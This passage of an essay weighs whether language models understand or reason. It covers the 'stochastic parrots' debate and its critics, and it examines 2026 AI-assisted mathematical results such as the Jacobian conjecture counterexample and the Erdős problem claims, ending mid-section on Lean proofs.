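A year later Bender wrote another paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Much of the paper deals with the environmental impact of large models and the biases in their data. Its best-known passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in training, according to how likely they are to go together and "without any reference to meaning".

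The passage also says people are fooled because listeners automatically form a picture of what a speaker has in mind, and readers do the same with a model's text, although nobody had anything in mind when the model produced it. In written testimony to the US Congress, Bender added that users contribute to this by phrasing their input to ChatGPT so that they can read the output as an answer. According to the Computer History Museum, Bubeck told the debate audience that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder", by which he meant that people have to judge it by probing a system in depth. Bender's objection is that the reader, rather than the model, does the understanding.

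Her explanation is strong for small talk, horoscopes and poems, which succeed by satisfying a reader, but much weaker when success doesn't depend on a reader. A proof checker such as Lean rejects a proof that has a gap, whatever its writer meant. If Lean accepts a model's proof, the proof's validity doesn't come from readers' interpretation. Readers may still supply everything else, including the idea that the model knew what the theorem was about.

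According to the 2021 passage, a language model's text does not rest on an intent to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. In *🎯🦜*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) accepts the point about intent but finds the one about the reader the hardest to accept, because a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. The passage's stated reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio notes the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people doing just that, but answers that the data preserve their wording without their intent.

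Margaret Mitchell published her own clarification in 2026 under the title *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. She applies the phrase to language models, not to the AI systems that companies build around them. Given that distinction, calling a language model a parrot doesn't settle what it can do when combined with a proof checker and human guidance. She also warns that people who find something humanlike in a system's output go on to assume that its mechanism is humanlike, and then describe it with words such as "thought" that people developed for other things.

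### A description or a hypothesis?

Bender clarified the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a May 2026 post called *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. She wrote that it is a description, not an empirical hypothesis, so nobody can disprove it. She also rejected novel output as an objection, because the output is still a remix. She allowed that models of images and text may meet her definition of understanding, but only in a very thin way.

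She had said similar things about the phrase before. In 2024 she called it "a way to make vivid the notion" that these systems do not understand, according to WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*. In June 2026 she told IEEE Spectrum that it was not an insult and that she had meant it for language models that generate text, not for all AI, according to AInauten's summary of the interview, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*.

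A description is not flawed just because some evidence cannot count against it. Zoologists do not reclassify a whale as a fish because it swims well, since "fish" does not mean "good swimmer". For the same reason, no one can infer how well a whale swims from its classification. If "stochastic parrot" only describes how developers build a model and what they train it on, the phrase is no basis for predicting which problems the model will solve, and people who use it to forecast failure are reading more into it than it means.

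The description is also hard to reconcile with the demand for extraordinary evidence, which makes sense only if something could meet it. If a model trained to predict text fails to understand by definition, then any output is as probable if the critic is right as if the critic is wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of output could be extraordinary evidence. On Bender's own terms, the evidence would have to be about what went into the model, or about whether anything inside it links words to what they are about. This standard is coherent and explains why she asked for open data, but it makes the claim about understanding partly empirical again.

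Some of the 2021 wording can also be tested. "Haphazardly" implies that the model has no dependable procedure, and researchers can check this by studying its internals. "Remix" is harder to test unless someone specifies the size of the pieces, because all writing rearranges existing letters and words. A model that copies an argument from its training data and changes the names is remixing in a way that counts against reasoning, but one that arranges individual symbols into a long valid proof that nobody had written is remixing only as every mathematician does.

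In a 2024 lecture, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that people might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers, according to TSL's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. As a claim about success rates, this is false. Someone who guesses at random on ten yes-or-no questions gets them all right about once in a thousand attempts, and language models do far better than that on much harder questions. She may have meant instead that nothing in the training aims at truth. That is fair for pre-training, which rewards predicting the next word in the data whether or not the text is true. It does not fit the reinforcement learning that now follows, which can reward correct answers.

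### What the 2020 paper predicted

Bender and Koller made a testable prediction in an appendix to their paper. They gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and had it complete the sentence five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict strings.

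Today's chatbots are a poor test of the prediction because their training went beyond predicting text. GPT-3 is a better test because OpenAI trained it only to predict text. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly when its prompt included a few solved examples. It added five-digit numbers correctly only about one time in ten, so it had not mastered the method children learn. But a pure language model could clearly add three and five, so the prediction was wrong in the year it was published.

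This weakens Bender and Koller's case more than one failed forecast usually would, because they had chosen arithmetic as a case in which language has to connect with an external world, "the world of arithmetic". Either GPT-3 learned some of that connection from form, or simple sums do not require it. Bender and Koller had already raised the second possibility for translation. If a model trained separately on text in two languages came to translate as accurately as one trained on matched sentences, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but one could also conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. Critics can always give this answer, but each time they do, they concede that one more task does not require understanding, and the claim that models lack it becomes less useful for predicting what models can do.

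Probability theory also limits how a critic can use failures. The same appendix shows GPT-2 giving advice to someone chased by a bear. One continuation suggests strapping the sticks to your chest, and another has Crocodile Dundee recommend hugging the bear. Bender and Koller attributed such answers to GPT-2 not knowing what the words mean. But if a model without understanding is more likely to give useless advice, a model with understanding is more likely to give good advice. So a critic who counts bad answers against understanding has to count good answers in its favour, though the weights can be very different. Advice about bears is easy to find online, so a sensible answer from a current chatbot is weak evidence of understanding, but it is still some evidence if GPT-2's nonsense was evidence against it.

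### Meaning from the relations between concepts

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill rejected the definition that the octopus argument starts from. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they defended the theory that meaning comes from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. For example, there is no object to point at for the word "prime", but someone knows a good deal about what it means if they know that a prime number has exactly two divisors, that 17 is prime and 15 is not, and that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes. A network could pick up such relations from text. Since these relations hold between a model's internal states, Piantadosi and Hill argue that researchers have to examine those states to find out whether the model has meanings, and cannot tell from the training data or the training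 task.

Bender and Koller had partly anticipated this. They agreed that networks capture which words are similar, but called this a weak reflection of meaning. They also denied that meaning could be a relation between words and some deeper grammatical structure, because people use language to convey intents.

A person who has only read about coconuts can say where they grow and what is inside them, but might still choose the wrong fruit from a table. The theory of conceptual role explains what this person knows, and Bender and Koller's account explains why the person might not recognize a coconut. This gap is much smaller in pure mathematics, because nobody learns about prime numbers by looking at one. The octopus argument is therefore weakest in the field where language models have produced their most striking results.

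### Training on more than text

Another reply accepts the definition but denies that it applies to current models. Bender and Koller wrote that their arguments do not cover some systems of their own day, those whose training data also specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. They added that a learner can pick up meaning to the extent that extra data, such as photographs or signs of whether a conversation succeeded, represent what speakers intend. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) makes a similar argument about the parrot label, saying that it describes only one stage of training and a kind of model very unlike today's.

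How much the extra training helps depends on what the model is learning about. In the Java example, the model couldn't learn what the code meant because it never saw the programs' inputs and outputs. A model that writes programs in a sandbox, runs them and is rewarded when they work does get inputs and outputs, so by the paper's own standard it could learn what Java code means. A chatbot that looks up whether a train has left is a less clear case. Salvaggio thinks the lookup makes the chatbot more useful but changes little about meaning, because the model still receives the train's status as text. Yet this text changes when the train leaves, so it is connected to the train in a way that an old web page is not. A person who checks departures by phone relies on the same kind of connection.

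Salvaggio has since narrowed the use of the metaphor. *on flocks* describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for systems of agents and uses the term "stochastic flocks" instead. A diagram of how the agents in Anthropic's Claude Code work prompted the change.

### Is "reasoning" the wrong word?

Other critics object to the vocabulary, an objection that does not depend on a theory of meaning. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) warns researchers that repeating poorly supported claims about language models contributes to stories shaped by business interests. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term "AI" to a grant proposal and says it was a marketing term from the start. In the same month, Bender and Nanna Inie published *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About "AI"*. In the debate with Bubeck, Bender preferred the term "automation".

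The computer scientist Bertram Højer makes this case about "reasoning" in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025). Researchers often define reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically, but Højer argues that they then apply the word to any output laid out in steps, regardless of what produced it. As an alternative, Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. Training makes these probabilities match the data but doesn't require them to follow logic.

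Højer turns this into two measures. Let t be a change to the text that preserves its logic, such as renaming the people in a puzzle. The model is approximately invariant if the distance between its predictions before and after the change stays below some small number ε:

distance(κ(· given x), κ(· given t(x))) ≤ ε

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions give to any set of next tokens. If a model answers "Anna" with probability 0.95, but gives the matching answer a probability of only 0.60 after two irrelevant sentences in the puzzle swap places, the distance is at least 0.35. The other measure concerns a rule of inference: if y follows from x by the rule, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

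These measures are useful because they turn "it only matches patterns" into a claim that can be measured. The conclusion Højer draws from them is less convincing. Højer writes that even a model that did well on both would only have shown that κ is stable, and that the right word for what it does would still be "inference", in the statistical sense of generalizing from data. But calling a system a Markov kernel describes only what goes in and what comes out, not how the system gets from one to the other. A pocket calculator is also a Markov kernel, with every probability equal to 0 or 1, and it does multiply. The network cannot store the kernel as a list, because the list would be as impossibly large as Block's table. It must compute its predictions by some method, and the argument is about that method.

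*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) examines abduction, which is inference from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone finds the lawn wet and supposes that it rained. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his three co-authors argue that models produce text that looks abductive because their training data is full of people's explanations. A model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. They accept that models often do nearly as well as people at choosing the best explanation for a story, but they argue that models don't take the next step of checking a hypothesis against the world.

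Part of Floridi and colleagues' case rests on the process being stochastic, which cannot be enough to rule out reasoning. They themselves say that medical programs effectively infer the best explanation when they calculate the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms, and those programs work entirely with probabilities. Their objection that the model lacks a check is stronger. They add that connecting a model to other systems that do the checking "only proves the point". It does for the network alone. But when a network proposes a lemma, reads the checker's error message and repairs the mistake, checking is part of the process, and their argument does not show that this larger process fails to reason.

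### Evidence that could meet the standard

The critics' practical advice leaves more room for evidence than their conceptual arguments do. Bender and Koller recommend that researchers evaluate a model on many tasks, analyse its successes as carefully as its errors, and use probes to find out what it has learned. They cite an experiment by Niven and Kao on BERT, which had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When Niven and Kao added altered versions of the questions, so that telltale words no longer pointed to the right answer, BERT's score fell to the level of guessing. Bender and Koller also think that if a system beats the rate at which human annotators agree with one another, the test probably has quirks that have nothing to do with meaning.

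In her 2026 article, Bender distinguishes three meanings of the claim that a system generalizes: it works on data that its developers held back, the same kind of algorithm works for different tasks after separate training on each, or the system learns as flexibly as a person. She treats testing on held-back data as standard practice but considers the pursuit of humanlike flexibility far more problematic, partly because researchers have taken a dataset's size or a test's variety as a sign of such flexibility. In the debate, she said that any benchmark is only a selection from a "whole wide world", and Bubeck also thought that benchmarks do not show understanding, the Computer History Museum reports.

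None of this gives a numerical threshold for "extraordinary" evidence. Floridi and colleagues note that in statistics, a researcher who permits only a very low rate of false positives is in effect asking for extraordinary evidence. A critic could use this approach by saying in advance, for example, that a model must pass a test that systems without the ability in question would pass less than once in ten thousand attempts.

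Bender's lecture slides also list questions to ask about any product sold as AI, including whether the input contains enough information to produce an accurate output, where the training data came from, and how the system was validated. A program meant to detect criminals from photographs of their faces fails on the first question, because a face does not show whether someone is a criminal. A system that proves theorems does well on the first and third, because the axioms and the statement contain everything a proof needs, and a checker can validate each result. But unless developers disclose the training data, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it already contained the decisive idea in a proof, which is one reason the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also asks for disclosure.

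## What does finding a counterexample show?

Some mathematical results are easy to check even when the people who announce them don't disclose how they found them. A conjecture is often a claim that every object of some kind has a certain property, and a counterexample is an object of that kind that lacks it. For example, 9 is a counterexample to the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime, because 9 = 3 × 3. Anyone who can multiply can confirm this, whether the 9 was found by a mathematician, found by a computer or chosen at random.

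A counterexample therefore establishes what the model produced, but not how the model produced it. People who treat it as evidence of reasoning usually argue that if neither memory nor blind search could plausibly have produced the counterexample, something more like reasoning probably did. This argument is much stronger in some cases than in others.

### The Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a formula on X and wrote that "the jacobian conjecture is false". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), he thanked Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for asking about the problem. He also thanked Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released in June, for working on it during the World Cup final.

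The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point to a new point by a formula that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, (x, y) → (x, y + x²) moves every point in the plane up by the square of its x-coordinate, and (x, y) → (x, y − x²) moves it back. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's rates of change at a point, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region there. A negative value means the map also turns the region into its mirror image, and zero means the map flattens it. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere.

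If the determinant at a point is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. Someone who knows where a point ended up and roughly where it started can then work out exactly where it started. In 1939, the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether knowing where the point ended up is enough when a polynomial map has the same nonzero determinant everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture is that it is enough, because another polynomial map always undoes the first.

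Other kinds of map can fail this test. On the spiral ramp of a multi-storey car park, two cars a few metres apart always occupy different spots on the floor plan, but two cars on different storeys can occupy the same one. Alpöge's map is a polynomial that behaves like the ramp. It sends (x, y, z) to the point (F₁, F₂, F₃), where:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

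F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 at every point. At the origin, F₁ changes at the same rate as z, F₂ at the same rate as y, and F₃ twice as fast as x. The map therefore doubles volumes there, which gives the 2, and exchanges x and z, which produces a mirror image and gives the minus sign. For the other points, a computer algebra program can expand the determinant, and every term that contains x, y or z cancels.

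To refute the conjecture, it is enough to find two points that the map sends to the same place. Alpöge gave three. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term except the z in F₁ is zero, so the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and y² is 9/4. Then:

F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

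F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

At (−1, 3/2, 13/2), xy, y² and z have the same values as before, so F₁ is again −1/4. Every term of F₂ and F₃ changes sign, so both are still 0. All three points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo F, because it would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points.

A day later, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the determinant and the three points with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. It also gave counterexamples in every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

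The blog minimaxir (2026) gave the map to 14 language models without web search, presenting it first as the user's own discovery and then as something a cat had typed by jumping on the keyboard. In the first version, seven models confirmed the counterexample, five wrongly claimed that the determinant varied, and two reached no verdict. The conclusions were similar in the second version. The models that were right had no reason to change their answer, because a formula's determinant doesn't depend on who wrote it.

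### A computer search that nobody called thinking

In 1966, L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin published another counterexample that anyone can check:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that at least five positive fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. Lander and Parkin found a counterexample with only four, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, where both sides equal 61,917,364,224. They found it by a direct search on a CDC 6600, one of the fastest computers of its day. The search settled a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer, but people did not generally take this as a sign that the computer could think.

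A simple version of such a search takes every set of four whole numbers, adds their fifth powers and tests whether the total is a fifth power. There are only about 18 million sets of four numbers up to 143, so a program that works through them in order will reach the right one without needing to judge which sets are promising. People chose the conjecture, the list of candidates and the test, and the computer ran the test quickly on each candidate.

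The same method could not have found Alpöge's map. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three has 360. Even if each coefficient could be only −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try, and they would not include Alpöge's, whose coefficients go up to 12. Maps that pass the test are also extremely rare. The determinant of a degree-seven map can have degree 18 and therefore 1,330 coefficients, all but one of which must be zero. Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao made a similar calculation in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He gives the number of conditions as 1,299, though his formula yields 1,329, and concludes that brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map.

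Alpöge's map has a symmetry that makes the search much smaller for anyone who knows to look for it. If you multiply x by any nonzero number t, divide y by t and divide z by t², you divide F₁ by t², divide F₂ by t and multiply F₃ by t. A degree-seven map with this symmetry has at most 26 nonzero coefficients, instead of 360. If they are whole numbers between −12 and 12, about 10³⁶ maps remain. A program that tested a million of them per second would get through only about 10¹⁰ in three hours, so whoever or whatever found the map must have narrowed the candidates further.

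### Where did the map come from?

Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, could not tell how Alpöge had found the map, beyond the fact that he had used Claude. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, shows how a person could have reached it by hand, making the simplest available choice at each step:

1. If a polynomial map can be undone by another, none of its components is a product of smaller polynomials. A map with a constant nonzero determinant and a component that does factor is therefore a counterexample. Van den Essen chose x + x²y + x³z as the third component, since it equals x(1 + xy + x²z).
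2. The other two components are a + bz and c + dz, where a, b, c and d are polynomials in x and y to be chosen later.
3. The determinant now contains terms in z² and z, which have to vanish. The z² term vanishes if b = u³ and d = xu² for some polynomial u. The z term then suggests u = 1 + λxy, where λ is an unknown number, and forms for a and c with only a few unknown coefficients.
4. Making the rest of the determinant constant leads to the equation 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is λ = −2/3.

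Van den Essen's derivation produces Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled. Each step narrows the choices for the next, so the derivation is reasoning by any ordinary standard. However, van den Essen knew that a counterexample existed and took the idea for the third component from Alpöge's map. The derivation proves that a short route to the map exists, but it is much weaker evidence that Fable took that route, or that anyone could easily have found it in June.

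Tao reached the map by another route, starting from the multiplication of polynomials. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. Multiplying each pair therefore gives the same cubic. Tao added conditions that cut the number of dimensions to three and arrived at essentially the same map. His derivation explains why the map sends three points to the same place, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step, which he called a miracle. According to Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026), others had found an infinite family of counterexamples and a geometric explanation within four days of Alpöge's post.

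Much less came out about what happened during the match. A programmer who posts as SonOfLilit wrote that many people had asked for Fable's chain of thought but nobody had published one. SonOfLilit's *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* describes an attempt to reconstruct one, in which one copy of Fable saw the map and wrote hints for finding it, and a second copy followed them. A run like this can show that Fable can carry out the steps once it has hints, but these hints came from a copy that already knew the answer. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that Alpöge did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

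On a forum, j2kun quoted a claim that the map almost certainly grew out of an older example by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin, which used fractions of polynomials. If so, the discovery would be partly a matter of recall. But the quotation came from a shared conversation with Claude, so it is poor evidence about what Fable did. Another commenter added that Alpöge or Mathew might have put Vitushkin's example in the prompt, in which case a person would have supplied an important part of the idea. *Schneier on Security's No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics (2026)* suggests instead that the model combined an intuition acquired in training with extensive computational search. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the result and would seem just as plausible if Fable had derived the map algebraically.

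### Is choosing well a form of reasoning?

The Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg said the result mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials", according to Smithsonian Magazine. He is right that mathematicians learn less from a counterexample than they might have from a proof. But the number of polynomials makes the discovery harder to explain as luck, since nearly all of them fail as counterexamples.

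Generate and check is a good explanation only if the generator succeeds often enough. Suppose each attempt has probability p of success, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts will produce at least one success about 63 per cent of the time, and five thousand will more than 99 per cent of the time. A company that reports only its successes could therefore have a generator that is nearly always wrong. But for a problem like the Jacobian conjecture, one in a thousand would be a surprisingly high success rate, and would itself need explaining.

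So it matters how the generator chooses its guesses. Imagine two searchers who both find the map on their thousandth attempt. Ann has read so many papers that she has a feel for what a useful map looks like, and she writes down a thousand guesses without referring to earlier ones. Ben checks which terms of the determinant did not cancel in each failed map and alters the next one to remove them. Shuffling Ann's guesses would not affect her chances, but Ben's make sense only in order. Because his success depends on his earlier steps, it fits the working definition of reasoning.

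Ann is a harder case. Her feel for maps carries over to new problems, which is half of the definition, and mathematicians often rely on this kind of judgement. Each guess might also result from several steps that she couldn't describe. But her feel might consist of a few habits, such as a preference for symmetrical formulas, that happen to work on this problem. We can't distinguish Ann from Ben by the map alone. A full record of the attempts would help, because it would at least show whether earlier failures influenced later candidates.

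### The unit distance problem

Two months before the Jacobian result, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A 10 by 10 grid has 180 such pairs if neighbouring points are one unit apart. In a larger grid, making the unit five grid steps long gives more pairs. A point far enough from the edge then has 12 partners. Four are straight across or up and down, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5².

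Other choices of unit give each point more partners, but the number grows very slowly as the grid gets bigger. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that for every ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. To refute this, somebody has to find arrangements of more and more points that have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for one fixed δ above zero.

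Such a counterexample is an infinite family of arrangements, and checking it means following a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that OpenAI published a companion paper in which nine mathematicians discussed the argument. The model had used algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics distant from the problem that nobody had successfully applied to it. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard traced the core of the proof to a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s.

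The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman called the result "a really impressive piece of work", and Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians later used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures, about sums and products of real numbers.

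Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, reviewed the model's full output. Most people who had worked on the conjecture believed it and tried to prove it, whereas the model looked for a disproof by applying and extending existing techniques. Bloom wrote that AI often gets its most surprising results by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed", and credited its patience and knowledge of technical machinery. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes Bloom's comments from an email by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thought the models were no "smarter" than mathematicians.

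Bloom's description is evidence that the model reasoned rather than recalled a finished answer. Someone who knows a theorem from the 1960s still has to see that it is relevant to points in a plane, and then work out how to apply it. Schneier on Security reasonably objects that an expert in algebraic number theory who had set out to find a counterexample would probably have succeeded. This makes the achievement less remarkable, but it is no reason to think that the model avoided the steps such an expert would have taken.

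Accounts differ on how much people contributed. According to Quanta Magazine, the model came up with the counterexample, while according to Smithsonian Magazine, it helped researchers solve the problem. Newport wrote that professional mathematicians identified the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's chain of thought, extracted the key parts and rewrote them as a shorter proof. Editors can repair gaps in an argument, but they can't extract an idea that the transcript doesn't contain, so this help matters less than it may seem to.

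A hint given beforehand would matter more. Nearly everyone believed the conjecture, so an instruction to look for a disproof would have removed one of the main obstacles, and a mention of algebraic number theory would have removed another. The number of attempts matters too. Marcus complained that outsiders did not know how many prompts OpenAI had tried, so "we have a numerator but not a denominator". Google DeepMind gave a denominator that same month, reporting that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

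### Answers that were already in the library

Bloom also runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a misrepresentation, because he marked a problem as open if he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted the post.

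GPT-5 had done something useful by finding these papers, which were obscure enough for a specialist to have missed them. François Charton of the start-up Axiom Math told Physics World that language models have "proven their worth at literature search". But the announcement had confused finding a proof in a paper with working one out.

The same mistake happened two months later with a single problem, number 333. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to produce a proof, which Barreto posted on Bloom's site on Christmas morning. According to Quanta Magazine, Barreto believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in 1977. GPT-5.2 may have worked out a new argument or learned the old one in training, so the proof became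 much weaker evidence of reasoning.

In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a systematic search of 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more already in print. Those nine are a good reason to be suspicious when someone announces that a model has solved an obscure problem.

This suspicion is much less plausible for the Jacobian conjecture. Stephen Smale included it in a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century, and specialists had spent decades looking for a proof or a counterexample. A correct counterexample takes minutes to check and would have become famous as soon as anyone published it. Fable could still have drawn on published techniques or related examples. Castelvecchi judged in May 2026 that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature (*AI is transforming mathematics.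 Will it conquer the field?*, 2026). But human mathematicians also reuse techniques, and choosing one and adapting it to a new problem can take a lot of reasoning.

Barreto and Price's experience also shows how much can depend on the person asking. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was. Price then had a fresh copy of the model check each proposed solution, and repeated this until one looked workable. This is generate and check with an unreliable checker, and Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the final result himself. In January, the pair used this approach to produce a proof for problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto confirmed the proof's logic with a separate AI tool built for the purpose.

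### Are language models especially good at counterexamples?

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an unreleased model called Astra. Gowers noticed that the most famous problems language models had solved were nearly all cases of finding an example or counterexample, and he asks why in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026).

Gowers rejects the idea that the models are suited to statements that begin "there exists", because logical form is a poor guide to what a problem involves. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Written out formally, his theorem begins "there exists a number N", but nobody would say that he had found an example of a number. In 1981, Efim Gluskin proved a statement with almost the same logical form, but he did it by constructing pairs of geometric spaces that differ from each other about as much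 as possible, which plainly is a matter of finding examples. Looking for a proof is also a search for something that exists.

Gowers thinks the models' strengths are more likely to be wide knowledge and speed. If so, they would do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, none of them very new, until one works. He lists eight ways to look for an example and suggests that four would suit a language model well: trying standard examples, building an object step by step to meet a list of easy conditions, choosing at random, and showing that almost any choice works. Three others require more judgement about whether an approach is making progress: leaving parts of the object unspecified until the argument requires a choice, trying to prove the opposite, and correcting a failed guess.

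Van den Essen's derivation, the best-documented route to the Jacobian map, uses the method of leaving parts unspecified, with a, b, c and d as polynomials to be chosen later. Gowers thinks this method needs judgement. The case therefore counts against his account of how the models work if Fable took a similar route, but supports it if Fable tested a large number of formulas by computer.

Gowers calls this judgement a "nose" for progress, and he doubted in August that the models had developed it to a human level. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often proposed approaches that seemed promising until he thought about them. It would also report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which was encouraging at first but less so after five reductions without visible progress. He suggests two reasons why training might not produce this judgement. Published proofs leave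 out the dead ends, so the training data contains few examples of how people give up on bad ideas. And a system that can explore thousands of paths with little effort has little need to be selective.

Gowers's other evidence is weaker. He writes that experts are often amazed by a model's solution, then realise that a suitable specialist could have found it with the right small hint. But many human proofs also look easy afterwards, and the hint may have been the hard part. Gowers acknowledges that when a model has an idea that looks deep, nobody can be sure it didn't find a similar argument in the literature. He suggests giving carefully designed problems to weaker models that developers have partly shielded from published mathematics, to see which kinds they can solve.

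Gowers expected the models to keep improving quickly. He said he would be convinced by a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, whose method was unlike anything he had thought of trying. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticizes another outlet for reducing his post to a claim that the models are poor creative thinkers. The pattern he noticed has since weakened, because the Riemann hypothesis, which Pagel lists among the year's results, was settled by a proof rather than a counterexample.

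The cases differ in which explanations they leave standing:

| Case | Recall of the answer | Blind search | Guided search | Decisive human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth powers, 1966 | Ruled out | Sufficient | Not needed | Yes: people designed the search |
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | Sufficient: GPT-5 found published answers | Not needed | Not needed | Yes: people had solved them |
| Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | Very unlikely | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
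| Unit distance, May 2026 | Very unlikely | Ruled out | Possible, with much adapting of known methods | Possible |

Shortcuts like those that help with multiple-choice tests also cannot explain the 2026 results. A model that guessed "false" would have had a fair chance of being right about the Jacobian conjecture but almost no chance of guessing the map.

Anthropic could test the remaining explanations by giving the problem to Fable 5 again, without web access or hints, and publishing every attempt. If the model found a counterexample in a large share of runs, and its later candidates corrected the faults of earlier ones, luck and human help would become poor explanations. The test has to use a model whose training ended before 19 July 2026, because the training data of any later model may include the answer.

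## Do machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures show more?

A counterexample needs only one good formula, which a lucky guess could in principle produce. A proof of a deep theorem can need thousands of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones, and a single false step ruins it. Luck is a much worse explanation for such a proof, and so is memory if nobody had proved the theorem before. But models often write proofs with the help of a program that rejects their mistakes, which makes it more plausible that they found the proof by generating attempts and checking them.

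### What Lean certifies

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, regardless of how the proof was found.

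People can still misread what a Lean proof establishes. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about code that an AI has written:

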